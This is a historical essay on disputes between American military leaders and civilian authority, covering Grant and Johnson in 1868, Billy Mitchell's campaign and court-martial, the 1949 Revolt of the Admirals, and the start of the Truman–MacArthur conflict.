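Johnson then looked for other generals. His *Executive Order* of February 12, which went out through Grant as the law required, created a new command for Sherman with headquarters in Washington. American Heritage's *Grant Puts The Army In Its Place* (2026) describes a bolder scheme from those weeks for a force of perhaps 10,000 men under Sherman with a direct link to the White House. Sherman declined to come to Washington.

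On February 21 Johnson dismissed Stanton outright, and Stanton refused to leave. The next day Johnson sent for General William Emory, who commanded the troops around Washington, and asked whether his forces had changed recently. Emory mentioned the army order that contained the text of the Command of the Army Act. Johnson read it and said it conflicted with the Constitution, which made him commander in chief. Emory pointed out that Johnson had approved the order himself, and that lawyers had advised officers to obey it whether or not the statute was constitutional.

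The House impeached Johnson on February 24. The ninth of its eleven articles accused him of trying to induce Emory to break the act and take orders from him directly. The evidence was thin because Johnson had asked questions and given his opinion of the law but had not issued an order. The Senate never voted on the ninth article. On the eleventh, which combined several charges, the Senate voted 35 to 19 to convict, one vote short of the two-thirds needed to remove him. It did not convict him on any other article.

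Grant came out of the fight far stronger than Johnson. The Republicans nominated him for president in 1868, and he took office in March 1869. His supporters had been discussing a candidacy since at least October 1866, so whatever his other motives, resisting Johnson also served his prospects.

### Whether Congress had the better claim

Schake concludes from the case that the president's power takes precedence in wartime when the two branches conflict, but that in peacetime "it is Congress's authority that is supreme in matters of military policy". The Reconstruction Acts support her up to a point, because Congress had passed them over a veto and the Constitution obliges a president to carry out the laws.

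The two statutes that protected Stanton and Grant are much weaker support, because both were probably unconstitutional. Congress repealed the Tenure of Office Act in 1887, and in 1926 the Supreme Court concluded that it had been invalid. No court ruled on the Command of the Army Act, but it looks at least as vulnerable. Chief Justice Chase, who presided at Johnson's trial, had written in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces". The act required the commander in chief to issue his orders through one particular officer and barred him from replacing that officer. Osborne says that Congress repealed the restriction in 1869, after Johnson left office. However, *An Act to repeal certain Provisions of Section six*, which Congress passed that January, dealt with a different section of the 1867 law, so the date is doubtful.

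Schake acknowledges that Congress was claiming powers beyond its constitutional limits. That undercuts her rule, because winning by exceeding its powers does not show that a branch had the better right to command.

Grant told Johnson that a statute binds an officer until a court strikes it down, and that principle is a better defense of his conduct than this rule. He could not know in 1868 what the Supreme Court would say in 1926, and he and his officers could be imprisoned for violating the statutes. If officers could ignore any law that the president called unconstitutional, Congress's power to make rules for the army would mean little. Grant's principle does not rank Congress above the president, and it applies in war as well as in peace. It is also consistent with his carrying out the orders that removed Sheridan and Pope. It does not cover his refusal to go to Mexico, which involved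 no statute.

The principle works only if someone can get the law before a court, and Johnson said that he was trying to. Sherman testified at the trial, according to Ross's *History of the Impeachment of Andrew Johnson*, that he had asked Johnson why lawyers could not bring a case without involving an army officer. Johnson told him that they had found it impossible, but that in court the law "would not stand half an hour". Stanton would have had to sue for his office if Grant had stayed, but he got it back when Grant left and so had no reason to sue.

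## Billy Mitchell's campaign for an independent air force, 1919–1926

Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, who had led American air units in France during the First World War, wanted to take military aviation away from the Army and the Navy and give it to a separate service run by flyers. He wanted Congress to pass a new law to do this, whereas Grant could defend himself with existing statutes. The Wilson, Harding and Coolidge administrations all opposed a separate service, so Mitchell took his case to Congress and the newspapers.

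Mitchell's model was Britain's Royal Air Force, which already controlled all of the country's military aircraft, including the navy's. On his way home in February 1919, he met Hugh Trenchard, who was about to take command of it. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history, Mitchell sailed to New York with posters, articles and data ready for a campaign. Jerome Hunsaker, a Navy aircraft designer on the same ship, considered him a "politician in uniform".

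### Why the departments refused

Army leaders answered Mitchell with the principle of unity of command. Two boards of generals concluded in 1919 that forces that fight together should train together under one commander, and that only armies on the ground could win wars. Mitchell had little evidence from the war to the contrary. Tate (1998), in *The Army and Its Air Corps*, notes that American pilots had dropped only 138 tons of bombs and had never flown more than 160 miles into enemy territory. Secretary of War Newton Baker added that a separate service would need its own weapons and supplies, duplicating the Army's. The Navy similarly argued that a fleet commander needed flyers who had trained with the fleet.

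Aircraft were expensive and soon became obsolete, while Congress kept cutting the Army. In 1923 the War Department accepted a plan to expand its Air Service, but then shelved it. Tate puts the plan's cost at $90 million a year, more than a third of the Army's budget.

The generals who opposed Mitchell also disagreed with Coolidge over money, but a 1921 law barred officials from asking Congress for more than the president's budget allowed. When a congressman asked Brigadier General Dennis Nolan why he did not simply say the amount was too small, Nolan replied, "That is a matter of law."

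### Testimony and bombs, 1919–1921

Baker gave witnesses a good deal of freedom and even let his assistant secretary, Benedict Crowell, testify for a separate air department. Mitchell testified to House and Senate committees in 1919 and was careless with facts. He told senators in August that naval aviation "does not exist as an air arm". The Navy had just abolished its aviation office, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute history, it had moved the work to other divisions. Mitchell also claimed that the Navy's senior advisory board agreed with him that air power could make surface fleets almost useless. The chief of naval operations demanded an explanation, and Baker had to admit that the claim "was not justified". After Mitchell testified to a House committee in October, the Navy secretary sent Baker eight examples of errors by Mitchell and two other officers.

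Mitchell kept his position despite all this, but Congress did not pass the law he wanted. A House bill for a department of aeronautics died in committee. A similar Senate bill reached the floor in January 1920, but its sponsor withdrew it to avoid a vote. That summer Congress kept the Air Service in the Army, and Mitchell became its assistant chief.

Mitchell told a congressional committee that he could prove an airplane could sink a battleship. He also said that the country could buy a thousand planes for the price of one battleship, which ignored the cost of bases and replacement planes. The Navy ran a secret test on an old battleship, mostly with dummy bombs, and announced that aircraft were unlikely to destroy a modern one. After a London magazine published photographs of the wreck, the Navy had to agree to open tests. In July 1921 Mitchell's crews sank the *Ostfriesland*, a captured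 German battleship, with 2,000-pound bombs. The ship was empty and could not move or shoot back, but the sinking impressed Congress. Senator William Borah asked whether the country should finish six battleships that would cost $240 million.

A joint Army and Navy board replied that aircraft could sink any ship but that the battleship was still the "backbone" of the fleet. General John Pershing, the Army chief of staff, signed its report. Mitchell wrote a report that contradicted it, and someone leaked Mitchell's to the press. His superior, General Charles Menoher, told the new secretary of war, John Weeks, that either he or Mitchell had to go, and it was Menoher who went. Tate finds the reasons unclear, though some writers think Weeks was afraid to take on an officer as popular as Mitchell.

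### The Lampert Committee and the move to Texas

In 1924 the House created a select committee under Florian Lampert of Wisconsin to investigate the air services. An inventor had accused Air Service officers of favoring certain manufacturers, but the committee soon took up air force independence as well. It held hearings from October 1924 to March 1925, and Mitchell was its most prominent witness. He testified that the United States ranked no higher than fifth among the world's air powers. He also said the Army's General Staff had ignored repeated warnings, and that aviation could not progress under departments with a "vested interest" against it.

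On January 19, 1925, after the *Washington Herald* put the testimony in its headlines, Weeks ordered Mitchell to supply facts supporting each of a series of underlined passages. Senator Wade had insisted during the Civil War that nobody could call a witness to account for what he told a committee, but Weeks was doing just that. Mitchell answered that he had given "my opinion expressed rather mildly".

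Mitchell's term as assistant chief was about to end, and Weeks advised Coolidge not to renew it. Weeks wrote that Mitchell's "whole course of action has been so lawless" that he was unfit for the position. Mitchell went back to his permanent rank of colonel and became air officer at Fort Sam Houston in San Antonio. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Billy Mitchell Court-Martial* (2012) calls the post an important job in a significant command, but Mitchell saw it as exile.

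General Mason Patrick, Menoher's successor as chief of the Air Service, also contradicted War Department policy before the Lampert Committee, but he kept his post. Patrick considered a united air force the "ultimate solution" but proposed, as a first step, an air corps within the Army, like the Marine Corps within the Navy. He had sent the plan to the department in writing in December 1924. Staff officers recommended rejecting it. One general wanted to make Patrick prove or withdraw his claims, but others overruled him. Patrick's case suggests that Weeks objected less to dissent before Congress than to Mitchell's accusations and desire for publicity.

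### The September statement

In Texas, Mitchell turned his testimony and articles into a book, *Winged Defense*, which came out on August 29, 1925. Within days a Navy seaplane disappeared on a flight to Hawaii. On September 3, a storm over Ohio tore apart the Navy airship *Shenandoah* and killed 14 of its crew. Navy Secretary Curtis Wilbur said the failures showed how well the oceans still protected the country from air attack.

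On September 5 Mitchell gave reporters a statement of about 6,000 words. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blast From Billy Mitchell* (2006) reprints extracts. He blamed the accidents on the "incompetency, criminal negligence, and almost treasonable administration of the national defense" by the two departments. He also accused them of deceiving Congress, saying that their witnesses "almost always" gave false or misleading information about aviation and that airmen who told the truth risked their careers. Four days later he called the reporters back and invited the War Department to court-martial him.

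The secretary of war brought charges on Coolidge's orders. Prosecutors used the 96th Article of War, a catch-all covering conduct harmful to "good order and military discipline" or likely to discredit the service. They counted the two statements separately to reach eight specifications, the particular acts alleged under a charge, and described the statements as insubordinate, contemptuous and disrespectful. They did not charge Mitchell with talking to the press without approval, although a centenary commentary, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Billy Mitchell* (2025), says the court convicted him of that.

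None of the specifications concerned what Mitchell had told Congress. According to Time's *ARMY & NAVY*, the War Department also conceded that the court would judge how he had made his accusations, not whether they were true.

### The trial

The court-martial opened in a Washington warehouse on October 28, 1925. Representative Frank Reid of Illinois led the defense. He also sat on the House's Lampert Committee and was helping to decide what it would say about Mitchell's ideas during the same period. Reid had three of the twelve generals removed from the court, including its president, Charles Summerall, whose air defenses in Hawaii Mitchell had once criticized.

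Prosecutors needed less than a day to show that Mitchell had made the statements. Reid then asked to call 73 witnesses to prove that they were true. Smithsonian magazine's *The Billy Mitchell Court-Martial* counts 41 defense witnesses. *The General the Military Tried to Silence* (2025) says that the court barred much of the technical evidence, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says that the judges gave Mitchell unusual leeway because the public was watching.

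Some of the evidence was damaging to the Navy. Margaret Lansdowne, the widow of the *Shenandoah*'s commander, testified that her husband had considered the flight political and made it under protest. She produced a letter in which he had asked the Navy to wait until thunderstorm season was over. She also said the Navy had tried to influence her testimony to its own inquiry.

Reid argued that the Constitution protected Mitchell's right to speak. The prosecution answered that if every soldier could ridicule his superior, the Army would "become a mob". Under cross-examination, Mitchell admitted that much of his statement was opinion and that some of his information came from newspapers. Prosecutors also said they could prove he had given inaccurate testimony to congressional committees, according to a cable report in The Press' *U.S. AIR FORCE* (1925). His testimony became evidence against him,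 though he was not on trial for it.

On December 17 the generals found Mitchell guilty on every specification. They suspended him from rank, command and duty for five years without pay, and said they had been lenient because of his war record. One of the judges, Douglas MacArthur, indicated 20 years later that he had voted against the verdict. Coolidge, who had ordered the charges, also reviewed the sentence and let Mitchell keep half his pay. Mitchell could not live on that and resigned on February 1, 1926.

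### How Coolidge took over the question

Coolidge had prepared for this fight for months. In March 1925, four days after agreeing not to reappoint Mitchell, he wrote to Dwight Morrow, a banker and college classmate, that he might want him to "look into the subject of airplanes for me". He waited until September 12, a week after Mitchell's statement, to appoint Morrow and eight others as a board of inquiry. The Lampert Committee had finished its hearings six months earlier but had not yet reported.

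The president chose the board's members, but he included a senator and two representatives. According to a catalogue entry from the University of North Texas Libraries (1925), the board held its hearings in a congressional committee's room, and that committee published the hearings.

Mitchell wasted his testimony by reading aloud from prepared statements, 35,000 words on the first day by Time's count. Morrow let him read without interruption. Major Henry "Hap" Arnold, a supporter who later led the Army's air forces in the Second World War, remembered wanting to yell at him to put down "that damned book" and answer questions.

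The Morrow Board reported on November 30, two weeks before the Lampert Committee and 17 days before the verdict. It found no danger of air attack on the United States and rejected both a separate air department and a single department of defense. It proposed smaller changes, including renaming the Air Service, adding an assistant secretary of war for aviation and giving airmen places on the General Staff.

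The Lampert Committee was more sympathetic to the airmen. Its 23 recommendations, which the U.S. Naval Institute printed, included a single department of national defense, a separate budget for each air service and a five-year building program. It wanted the Army and Navy each to have at least $10 million a year for new aircraft. The Air Force Historical Support Division's *1926 -- The U.S. Army Air Corps Act* says the committee also proposed an independent air force, but no such proposal appears among the 23. Reid filed a separate report closer to Mitchell's views. He added that officers, especially junior ones, feared punishment for testifying to Congress, and that no witness had refuted this.

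### What Congress passed

Mitchell's friends kept lobbying after the trial. Arnold and Major Herbert Dargue were involved in circulars supporting a bill based on Patrick's plan, allegedly printed on an Air Service mimeograph machine. Patrick reprimanded both men and sent Arnold to a cavalry post in Kansas. Coolidge then told reporters that officers could "give their opinions when they are asked" but "shouldn't volunteer to influence legislation" (Coolidge, 1926, *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*). His rule permitted testimony like Mitchell's to the Lampert Committee, but not the campaign around it.

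He also wanted a law that carried out the Morrow report and went no further. On March 3, 1926, the House Military Affairs Committee voted 16 to 5 against creating a department of air. Patrick's plan lost 11 to 10, and so did the War Department's bill. Members then worked out a compromise in which Patrick accepted most of Morrow's recommendations and the War Department accepted a five-year program.

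The Air Corps Act of July 2, 1926, gave the airmen a new name, an assistant secretary and air sections on the General Staff, as Morrow had proposed. It also gave them a five-year program, as Lampert's committee had wanted, with a goal of 1,800 airplanes. It did not create a department of defense or a separate air budget. The program started a year late, and Congress never funded it adequately.

Like the Air Force when it tried to retire the A-10, Mitchell wanted to change the existing arrangement, so a disagreement between Congress and the president could not help him. Creating an independent air force required a new law, which Coolidge could veto.

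### Martyr or insurgent

Mitchell's admirers see him as a whistleblower whom the Army punished for being right. In 1956 his son asked the Air Force to overturn the verdict, and a review board later agreed, by four votes to one, that the court had tried Mitchell for his views. Air Force Secretary James Douglas let the verdict stand. He accepted that events had vindicated many of Mitchell's beliefs but held that this could not excuse the language Mitchell had used on active duty.

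Historians have become harsher toward Mitchell. Rondall Rice, whose book is reviewed in HistoryNet's *The Politics of Air Power*, writes that Mitchell's circle "engaged in what amounted to an insurrection" with the help of allies in Congress and the press. "Insurrection" overstates it, because the airmen were trying to persuade Congress to pass a law and Mitchell submitted to trial. But Hap Arnold, Mitchell's ally, wrote that "Billy had it coming" under the Army's code.

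It is also unclear whether the sacrifice achieved much. Coolidge appointed the Morrow Board six weeks before the trial began, although the 2025 centenary commentary credits the trial with prompting it. The September statement is more likely to have prompted the board, though Coolidge had been considering an inquiry since March. Two of Mitchell's followers, Carl Spaatz and Ira Eaker, thought the episode was essential to make the public notice how the country had neglected military aviation. Arnold thought even an acquittal would have changed little, because air power could not advance until the late 1930s, when aircraft were better and the world was more dangerous. The Air Force became independent in 1947, and two years later it was competing with the Navy for the same money to fund its bombers and the Navy's carriers.

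The case for seeing Mitchell as a martyr is strongest on his transfer to Texas, which his admirers tend to treat as a prelude to the trial. Weeks demanded proof of what Mitchell had told a House committee and then advised against keeping him in his post. Weeks was entitled to an assistant chief he trusted, and his complaints went well beyond the testimony. Still, any officer watching could conclude that answering Congress frankly would hurt his career, as Reid warned in his report.

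## The Revolt of the Admirals, 1949

In 1949 most of the Navy's high command, including its service chief, attacked the Air Force's newest bomber and the defense secretary's decisions before a House committee, in what the press called the "revolt of the admirals". Billy Mitchell had the support of only a small circle of flyers when he campaigned against his own service's leaders.

### Less money and a new department

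The National Security Act of 1947 put the Army, the Navy and a newly independent Air Force under a single secretary of defense. Many naval officers had opposed this arrangement, known as unification. They feared losing their aircraft to the new service, as Britain's navy had lost its own in 1918, and they thought the Army wanted to absorb the Marine Corps. The law let the Navy keep both, but it did not settle which service would drop atomic bombs. At Key West, Florida, in March 1948, the service chiefs gave the Air Force the lead in strategic bombing, meaning attacks on an enemy's cities and industry, but did not exclude the Navy from it.

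President Harry Truman was cutting defense spending to avoid deficits. The services wanted about $29 billion for fiscal year 1950, and he capped them at $14.4 billion. The Navy received the smallest share. It also had trouble explaining what it would do in a war with the Soviet Union, which had an enormous army but few warships.

The Air Force had a convincing answer in the B-36, a huge propeller-driven bomber that could attack targets 4,000 miles away and return. The Navy hoped to compete by building the *United States*, an aircraft carrier big enough to launch bombers carrying atomic weapons. *The Formative Years*, the Pentagon's official history of the period, puts the ship's cost at $190 million without aircraft. The 39 other ships in its task force would have brought the total to $1.265 billion.

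Louis Johnson, who became defense secretary on March 28, 1949, had been Truman's chief fundraiser in the 1948 election. He had also sat on the board of Consolidated Vultee, or Convair, the company that built the B-36. On April 15 he asked the Joint Chiefs whether to finish the carrier, for which Congress had already voted money. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, said yes. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the Air Force said no, and so did General Omar Bradley of the Army, who had approved the ship a year earlier.

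On April 23, five days after the shipyard laid the keel, Johnson cleared his decision with Truman and ordered work to stop. Denfeld received a copy of the press release 40 minutes after delivering the chiefs' opinions. Johnson had not consulted the congressional committees or Navy Secretary John Sullivan, who was in Texas. Sullivan resigned in protest, although he had asked Truman in March to let him go.

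Disagreement between Congress and the president might save the 14 divisions in the earlier example, but it could not save the carrier, because the administration treated the appropriation as permission to build the ship and not as an order to spend the money. The officers needed Congress to force Johnson to build it, or at least to embarrass him into changing his mind.

### The anonymous document

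Naval officers soon began discussing a publicity campaign for the carrier. Captain Arleigh Burke, a celebrated destroyer commander, ran an office called Op-23, which Denfeld had set up to study unification. Burke's staff gathered material supporting the carrier and opposing the B-36, and they worked so secretly that reporters suspected them of doing something worse.

That April and May, an unsigned paper circulated in Washington. It called the B-36 a "billion-dollar blunder" and alleged that Johnson and Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington had pushed the bomber for corrupt reasons. Cedric Worth, a former Hollywood scriptwriter who worked as a civilian assistant to the under secretary of the Navy, wrote it with help from Commander Thomas Davies, Burke's deputy. Much of the information came from Glenn Martin, an aircraft manufacturer who had lost an Air Force contract when the money went to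 the B-36.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals*, Worth gave copies of the paper to Martin, who made more for influential contacts, and to others, including members of Congress. Carl Vinson, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, saw that it was dubious and tried to avoid the subject. But James Van Zandt, a Pennsylvania Republican on the committee who had served in the Navy during the war, used it for a speech on the House floor.

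On May 25 Van Zandt asked the House to set up a special panel to investigate "ugly, disturbing reports". Some claimed that Convair had helped Johnson raise campaign money for the Democrats, and others that Symington would leave office to run a new aircraft conglomerate. Van Zandt's speech gave his party a scandal about Truman's fundraiser, while Worth and Martin stayed out of sight.

Vinson saw the special panel as a challenge to his authority and offered a resolution giving the inquiry to his own committee. The House passed it in June. Besides the alleged corruption, the resolution covered the canceled carrier, strategic bombing and the division of work among the services, so a false accusation led to the hearing on strategy that the Navy wanted.

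The Navy first had to sit through the hearing on the accusation, from August 9 to 25. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Battle of the B-36* (1996), by an Air Force historian, describes the Air Force's thorough preparation. Symington put a Harvard law professor in charge of the case, and Air Force investigators traced the paper to Worth. Worth admitted on the stand that he had written it and took back the charges. Vinson announced that he had found "not one iota, not one scintilla of evidence" of fraud or favoritism.

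The Navy fired Worth on the committee's recommendation. Davies and others in Op-23 admitted that they had helped him, but a Navy court of inquiry accepted that they hadn't known he would circulate the paper outside the department. Many reporters doubted this and assumed that the Navy's leaders had organized the whole affair. Burke had already warned a colleague that the B-36 inquiry might turn "at any time, into an investigation of the Navy".

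### Crommelin and the Bogan letter

Francis Matthews, an Omaha lawyer, succeeded Sullivan as Navy secretary. He admitted that his only naval experience was rowing a boat on a lake. After the Worth affair, he wanted to finish the hearings quickly and told the admirals to tone down their criticism of the Air Force, but they still wanted to make their case.

In September Captain John Crommelin, a decorated naval aviator, called reporters to his home and accused Johnson and members of the Joint Chiefs of trying to eliminate the Navy as a separate service. He said the Navy was being "nibbled to death". Denfeld thought officers were free to give their personal opinions. When Matthews removed Crommelin from the Joint Staff, Crommelin moved to a post on Denfeld's staff that usually went to a rear admiral. Matthews was furious, and Denfeld quickly found Crommelin a less senior job. Matthews and Denfeld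 then ordered officers to clear speeches and articles with the secretary's office.

Matthews had meanwhile asked senior officers for advice on problems that might come up at the hearings. On September 20 Vice Admiral Gerald Bogan, a fleet commander in the Pacific, wrote back that morale was lower than at any time since he became an officer in 1916, and that he supported Crommelin's views. The letter was confidential, but it went through official channels, and Denfeld added a note agreeing with Bogan.

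In early October Crommelin gave the correspondence to the press. The disclosure hurt Matthews far more than Crommelin's own complaints had, because it revealed that the Navy's top officer sympathized with them. Matthews suspended Crommelin, but the publicity made it impossible to put off the hearings.

In another leak, Vice Admiral John Price told the *Washington Post* that Matthews had forbidden Navy leaders to testify against the B-36. The story was wrong, and the Navy's inspector general raided Op-23 while looking for its source.

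### The October hearings

The committee heard 36 witnesses between October 6 and 21, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Matthews had promised that no one in the Navy would suffer for testifying. Vinson opened by warning that the committee would not "permit or tolerate any reprisal against any witness".

Matthews testified first and blamed the trouble on "several naval aviators" who had never accepted unification. Some of the naval officers in the room laughed at him. He then argued that open testimony from Admiral Arthur Radford, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, might help an enemy, and asked the committee to hear Radford behind closed doors. The committee refused, according to Time's *Revolt of the Admirals*.

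Radford attacked both the B-36 and what he called the "atomic blitz", the theory that land-based bombers with atomic weapons could decide a war alone. He said that fighters would shoot down an unescorted B-36, and that from 40,000 feet the bomber could hit only very large targets, such as cities. He also argued that a war of annihilation would be "morally reprehensible" and leave no basis for a decent peace. Mitchell had once mocked the admirals' battleships, and Radford now called the heavy bomber "the battleship of the air". He also called the B-36 a "billion-dollar blunder", a phrase from the anonymous document.

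Vinson asked Radford whether these were the Navy's official views. Radford said they were not, but that practically every experienced officer shared his feelings on the main issue, and he listed admirals until Vinson stopped him. Time thought the list too impressive to dismiss. Several of the Navy's wartime leaders then testified in person, including Ernest King, Chester Nimitz and William Halsey.

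Technical witnesses supported Radford's points one at a time. Captain Frederick Trapnell, the Navy's leading test pilot, said that Navy jets had made interceptions at 40,000 feet by day and night, and could attack a B-36 with a speed advantage of over 100 miles per hour. Commander Eugene Tatom, who testified on bombing accuracy, damaged the Navy's case by claiming that a man could stand without serious injury at one end of a runway at Washington's airport while an atomic bomb exploded at the other. Johnson and several members of Congress called this absurd.

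The Navy's case had bigger problems. The current war plans relied mainly on older bombers flying from Britain and Okinawa, not on the B-36. Symington testified that the B-36 made up 2.9 percent of the aircraft the Air Force was buying in fiscal years 1949 to 1951, and 16.3 percent of the cost. The moral objection was also awkward for officers who wanted a carrier that could launch atomic bombers. In late 1947, Rear Admiral Daniel Gallery had proposed making atomic attack the Navy's main mission, and Denfeld had praised his initiative. Hanson Baldwin of the *New York Times*, a Naval Academy graduate who usually took the Navy's side, wrote that some of its interest in morality "seems new-found".

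Denfeld testified last for the Navy, on October 13, and his record on the Joint Chiefs put him in a difficult position. He had approved war plans that began with atomic bombing, agreed in February and April to buy more B-36s, and signed a June endorsement of strategic bombing written for this same committee. He now said that he supported the "broad conclusions" of the officers before him, though he called himself an advocate of strategic bombing. Most of his statement dealt with how Johnson had treated the Navy. He complained of "arbitrary reductions" and asked that each service be free to design its own weapons within its budget. He also contradicted Matthews by saying that "the entire Navy" was worried, not just a few aviators.

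General Bradley, whom Truman had made chairman of the Joint Chiefs in August, gave the harshest reply. He argued that the country could not afford an army as large as the Soviet Union's, so its best protection was the threat of quick retaliation from the air. He said the Navy's main job was to keep the sea lanes open, and that large carriers for attacking land targets would be "nice to have" but would take money from more important forces. He thought the admirals were angry about their lost carrier and smaller budget, and in "open rebellion against the civilian control". He compared them to football players, "fancy dans" who would not try hard unless they could call the plays. Bradley called his testimony his "personal views", but they agreed with the administration's policy, so he took no risk by giving them.

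The committee had to judge this argument without the best evidence, because Johnson had refused to open the Joint Chiefs' files. Denfeld had helped keep them closed. In June he, Bradley and Vandenberg had agreed to vouch for strategic bombing strongly enough that its members would not ask for secret plans.

In a secret study finished in May, a committee of officers had estimated that if every planned atomic bomb reached its target, the Soviet Union would temporarily lose 30 to 40 percent of its industrial capacity and suffer up to 6.7 million casualties. The committee doubted that this alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe. But it called bombing the only way to do serious damage quickly and urged the United States to be ready to use it.

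A second study, which Truman heard about in January 1950, predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the bombers would be lost and found that the Air Force lacked the bases and fuel to carry out the whole plan. According to one eyewitness, Johnson said the study had shown the B-36 was a good plane, and Truman snapped, "No dammit, they said just the opposite." The two studies support some of Radford's doubts about what bombing could achieve but, as the OSD Historical Office points out, they do not support the Navy's broader claim that bombing was a bad strategy.

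### What Vinson wanted

Vinson had looked after the fleet in Congress for so long that he called it "my Navy". He was also feuding with Johnson over money. Johnson had promised to cut $800 million from the current budget, including $353 million from the Navy, after Congress had settled what the services should get.

The admirals gave Vinson a public platform for that fight. During the hearings he asked Matthews what Johnson's cuts would do to national security. Matthews, who had been defending the administration against his own officers, answered that the cuts "would very definitely impair it". Vinson then complained that Johnson set figures "without the slightest idea" of their effect.

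Vinson, the Navy's most powerful friend in Congress, did not want the admirals' carrier, though the Navy had risked its reputation to get the ship back. When Johnson testified on the last day of the hearings, he and Vinson were polite to each other. In Time's *The Incorrigible & Indomitable*, Johnson calls the admirals "a grand lot" and Vinson congratulates him on "a very fine statement". Vinson also told him, "You did the right thing in canceling the carrier", and said he would have done the same.

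The House Armed Services Committee published its report, *Unification and strategy*, on March 1, 1950. The committee condemned the "summary manner" in which Johnson had canceled the ship without consulting Congress, and declared that national defense was "not strictly an executive department undertaking". It also questioned whether Army and Air Force generals were qualified to judge a naval vessel. But it accepted that the budget was too tight to resume construction, and it left the B-36 program alone. It proposed rotating the chairmanship of the Joint Chiefs every two years and adding the commandant of the Marine Corps as a member. A Marine general had told the committee that his service was close to elimination.

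Vinson thus defended Congress's authority over the military while giving up little, and he avoided ruling on strategy. Johnson and Symington also benefited, because a committee with many friends of the Navy had cleared them of corruption.

### Denfeld's removal

On August 11, Truman announced that he was reappointing Denfeld for two more years, starting in December (Truman Library, *The President's News Conference*, 1949). When the hearings ended on October 21, Johnson told the services not to take reprisals against witnesses. Six days later, Matthews asked Truman to transfer Denfeld, and Truman agreed the same day (Truman, *Memorandum for the Secretary of the Navy*, 1949).

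Matthews wrote that he had recommended the reappointment because he believed he and Denfeld agreed on all important questions. He complained that their working relationship had steadily worsened since then. "A military establishment is not a political democracy," he added, and there could be "no twilight zone in the measure of loyalty to superiors". When a reporter asked Truman that afternoon how the transfer squared with the promise of no reprisals, he answered, "The letter will speak for itself," according to a transcript from the Truman Library (1949).

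In its 1950 report, the House committee called the removal "a reprisal against him for giving testimony" and said it would intimidate future witnesses. The committee also accused the administration of breaking its promises and violating the unification law, which since August 1949 had allowed a service chief to bring recommendations to Congress on his own initiative.

Matthews had some grounds for wanting Denfeld removed. A secretary needs a service chief who will carry out his policies, and Denfeld had let Crommelin off lightly and endorsed Bogan's letter before he testified. The columnist Drew Pearson wrote in his diary that Johnson had decided to fire Denfeld before the inquiry ended, though Johnson may still have made that decision after Denfeld testified on October 13.

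Even so, the committee was mostly right. Matthews had been content with Denfeld in August, and the main changes after that were Denfeld's note on Bogan's letter and his testimony. Matthews himself had asked for the advice in the letter, and the committee had asked for the testimony under a promise of protection. Denfeld lost his post for giving civilians honest answers that Matthews disliked.

Denfeld refused a command in Europe and retired. Bogan also retired rather than take a lesser post. Crommelin got a reprimand but kept criticizing defense officials. The new chief of naval operations, Forrest Sherman, put him on indefinite furlough, and he left the Navy early. Sherman, an aviator who had stayed out of the fight, also closed Op-23.

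Congress had more success with Burke. Matthews struck him from the promotion list, but members of Congress protested, and in December Truman approved a revised list that included him. Burke later became chief of naval operations. Radford, who had led the attack, kept his Pacific command and later became chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

### Korea and the Navy's recovery

The Navy's fortunes soon improved so much that the revolt could look like a success. In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South, and Truman sent American forces to fight without atomic weapons. Carrier aircraft provided most of the air support for ground troops in the early days of the war. In September, Marines led a large landing at Inchon, behind the North Korean army, though Bradley had told Vinson's committee that amphibious landings on the scale of Sicily and Normandy would never happen again. The Navy expanded its carrier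 force from 15 ships to 27, and in 1955 it commissioned the *Forrestal*, a supercarrier with much the same purpose as the *United States*.

The revolt caused little of this. Budget requests are the best test of its effect, because the hearings ended eight months before the war began. Truman requested $14.2 billion for the armed forces in January 1949, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1962). In January 1950, after the admirals' warnings, he requested $13.5 billion. Funding rose only after the invasion, and it rose for every service. The Army doubled in size and the Air Force nearly did, though their leaders had testified against the Navy. The Naval History and Heritage Command concludes that the events of 1950 made the revolt moot.

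The reason for the new carrier's approval is less clear. By one account, Johnson approved its construction on June 22, 1950, three days before the invasion of South Korea. If so, the war did not prompt the decision, and the admirals' campaign may have helped persuade him. Sherman deserves at least as much credit, because he worked well with the other chiefs and was pressing for carriers from inside the administration. Either way, the Navy built the ship with money from the wartime budgets.

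The historian Jeffrey Barlow notes that the Navy kept its aviation despite losing the fight. However, it had already secured that in its 1948 agreements with the Air Force. The Marines gained something more definite in 1952, when Congress fixed a minimum size for the Corps and gave the commandant a voice among the Joint Chiefs on matters that concerned it, much as the commandant had requested in 1949. But the Marines' fighting in Korea probably persuaded more members of Congress than the 1949 testimony had.

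Johnson also lost his job in September 1950, when Truman asked him to resign because the Korean War had exposed the effects of his defense cuts, not because of how he had treated Denfeld.

The Strategy Bridge's *I Am the Monarch of the Sea* (2018) argues that the admirals wanted to decide the Navy's strategy, forces and budget themselves, which inevitably meant rejecting civilian control. That claim is too sweeping for the testimony, which Vinson's committee, a civilian authority, had requested. It fits the leaks and the anonymous document better, because Worth and his helpers tried to discredit two civilian officials with charges they could not prove. After 1949, the Navy worked on its public reputation instead, most famously through the television series *Victory at Sea*.

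## MacArthur's dismissal and the Senate hearings, 1951

General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded American and United Nations forces in the Korean War, wanted to attack China itself, which President Truman opposed. MacArthur argued his case in public statements and in a letter to the Republican leader in the House, and Truman fired him in April 1951. Congress then gave him a long hearing on strategy, as it had given the admirals two years earlier, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the hearing to answer him.

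### Two plans for Korea

After MacArthur's landing at Inchon in September 1950, Truman let him pursue the North Korean army across the 38th parallel, the prewar border, to unite the country. In late November Chinese armies attacked and drove him back. Truman then settled for restoring South Korea and tried to keep the fighting inside the peninsula. He thought the Cold War would be decided in Europe, where a wider war in Asia would weaken the American position. American Heritage's *Truman Vs. MacArthur* adds that Truman changed his aim without telling the voters.

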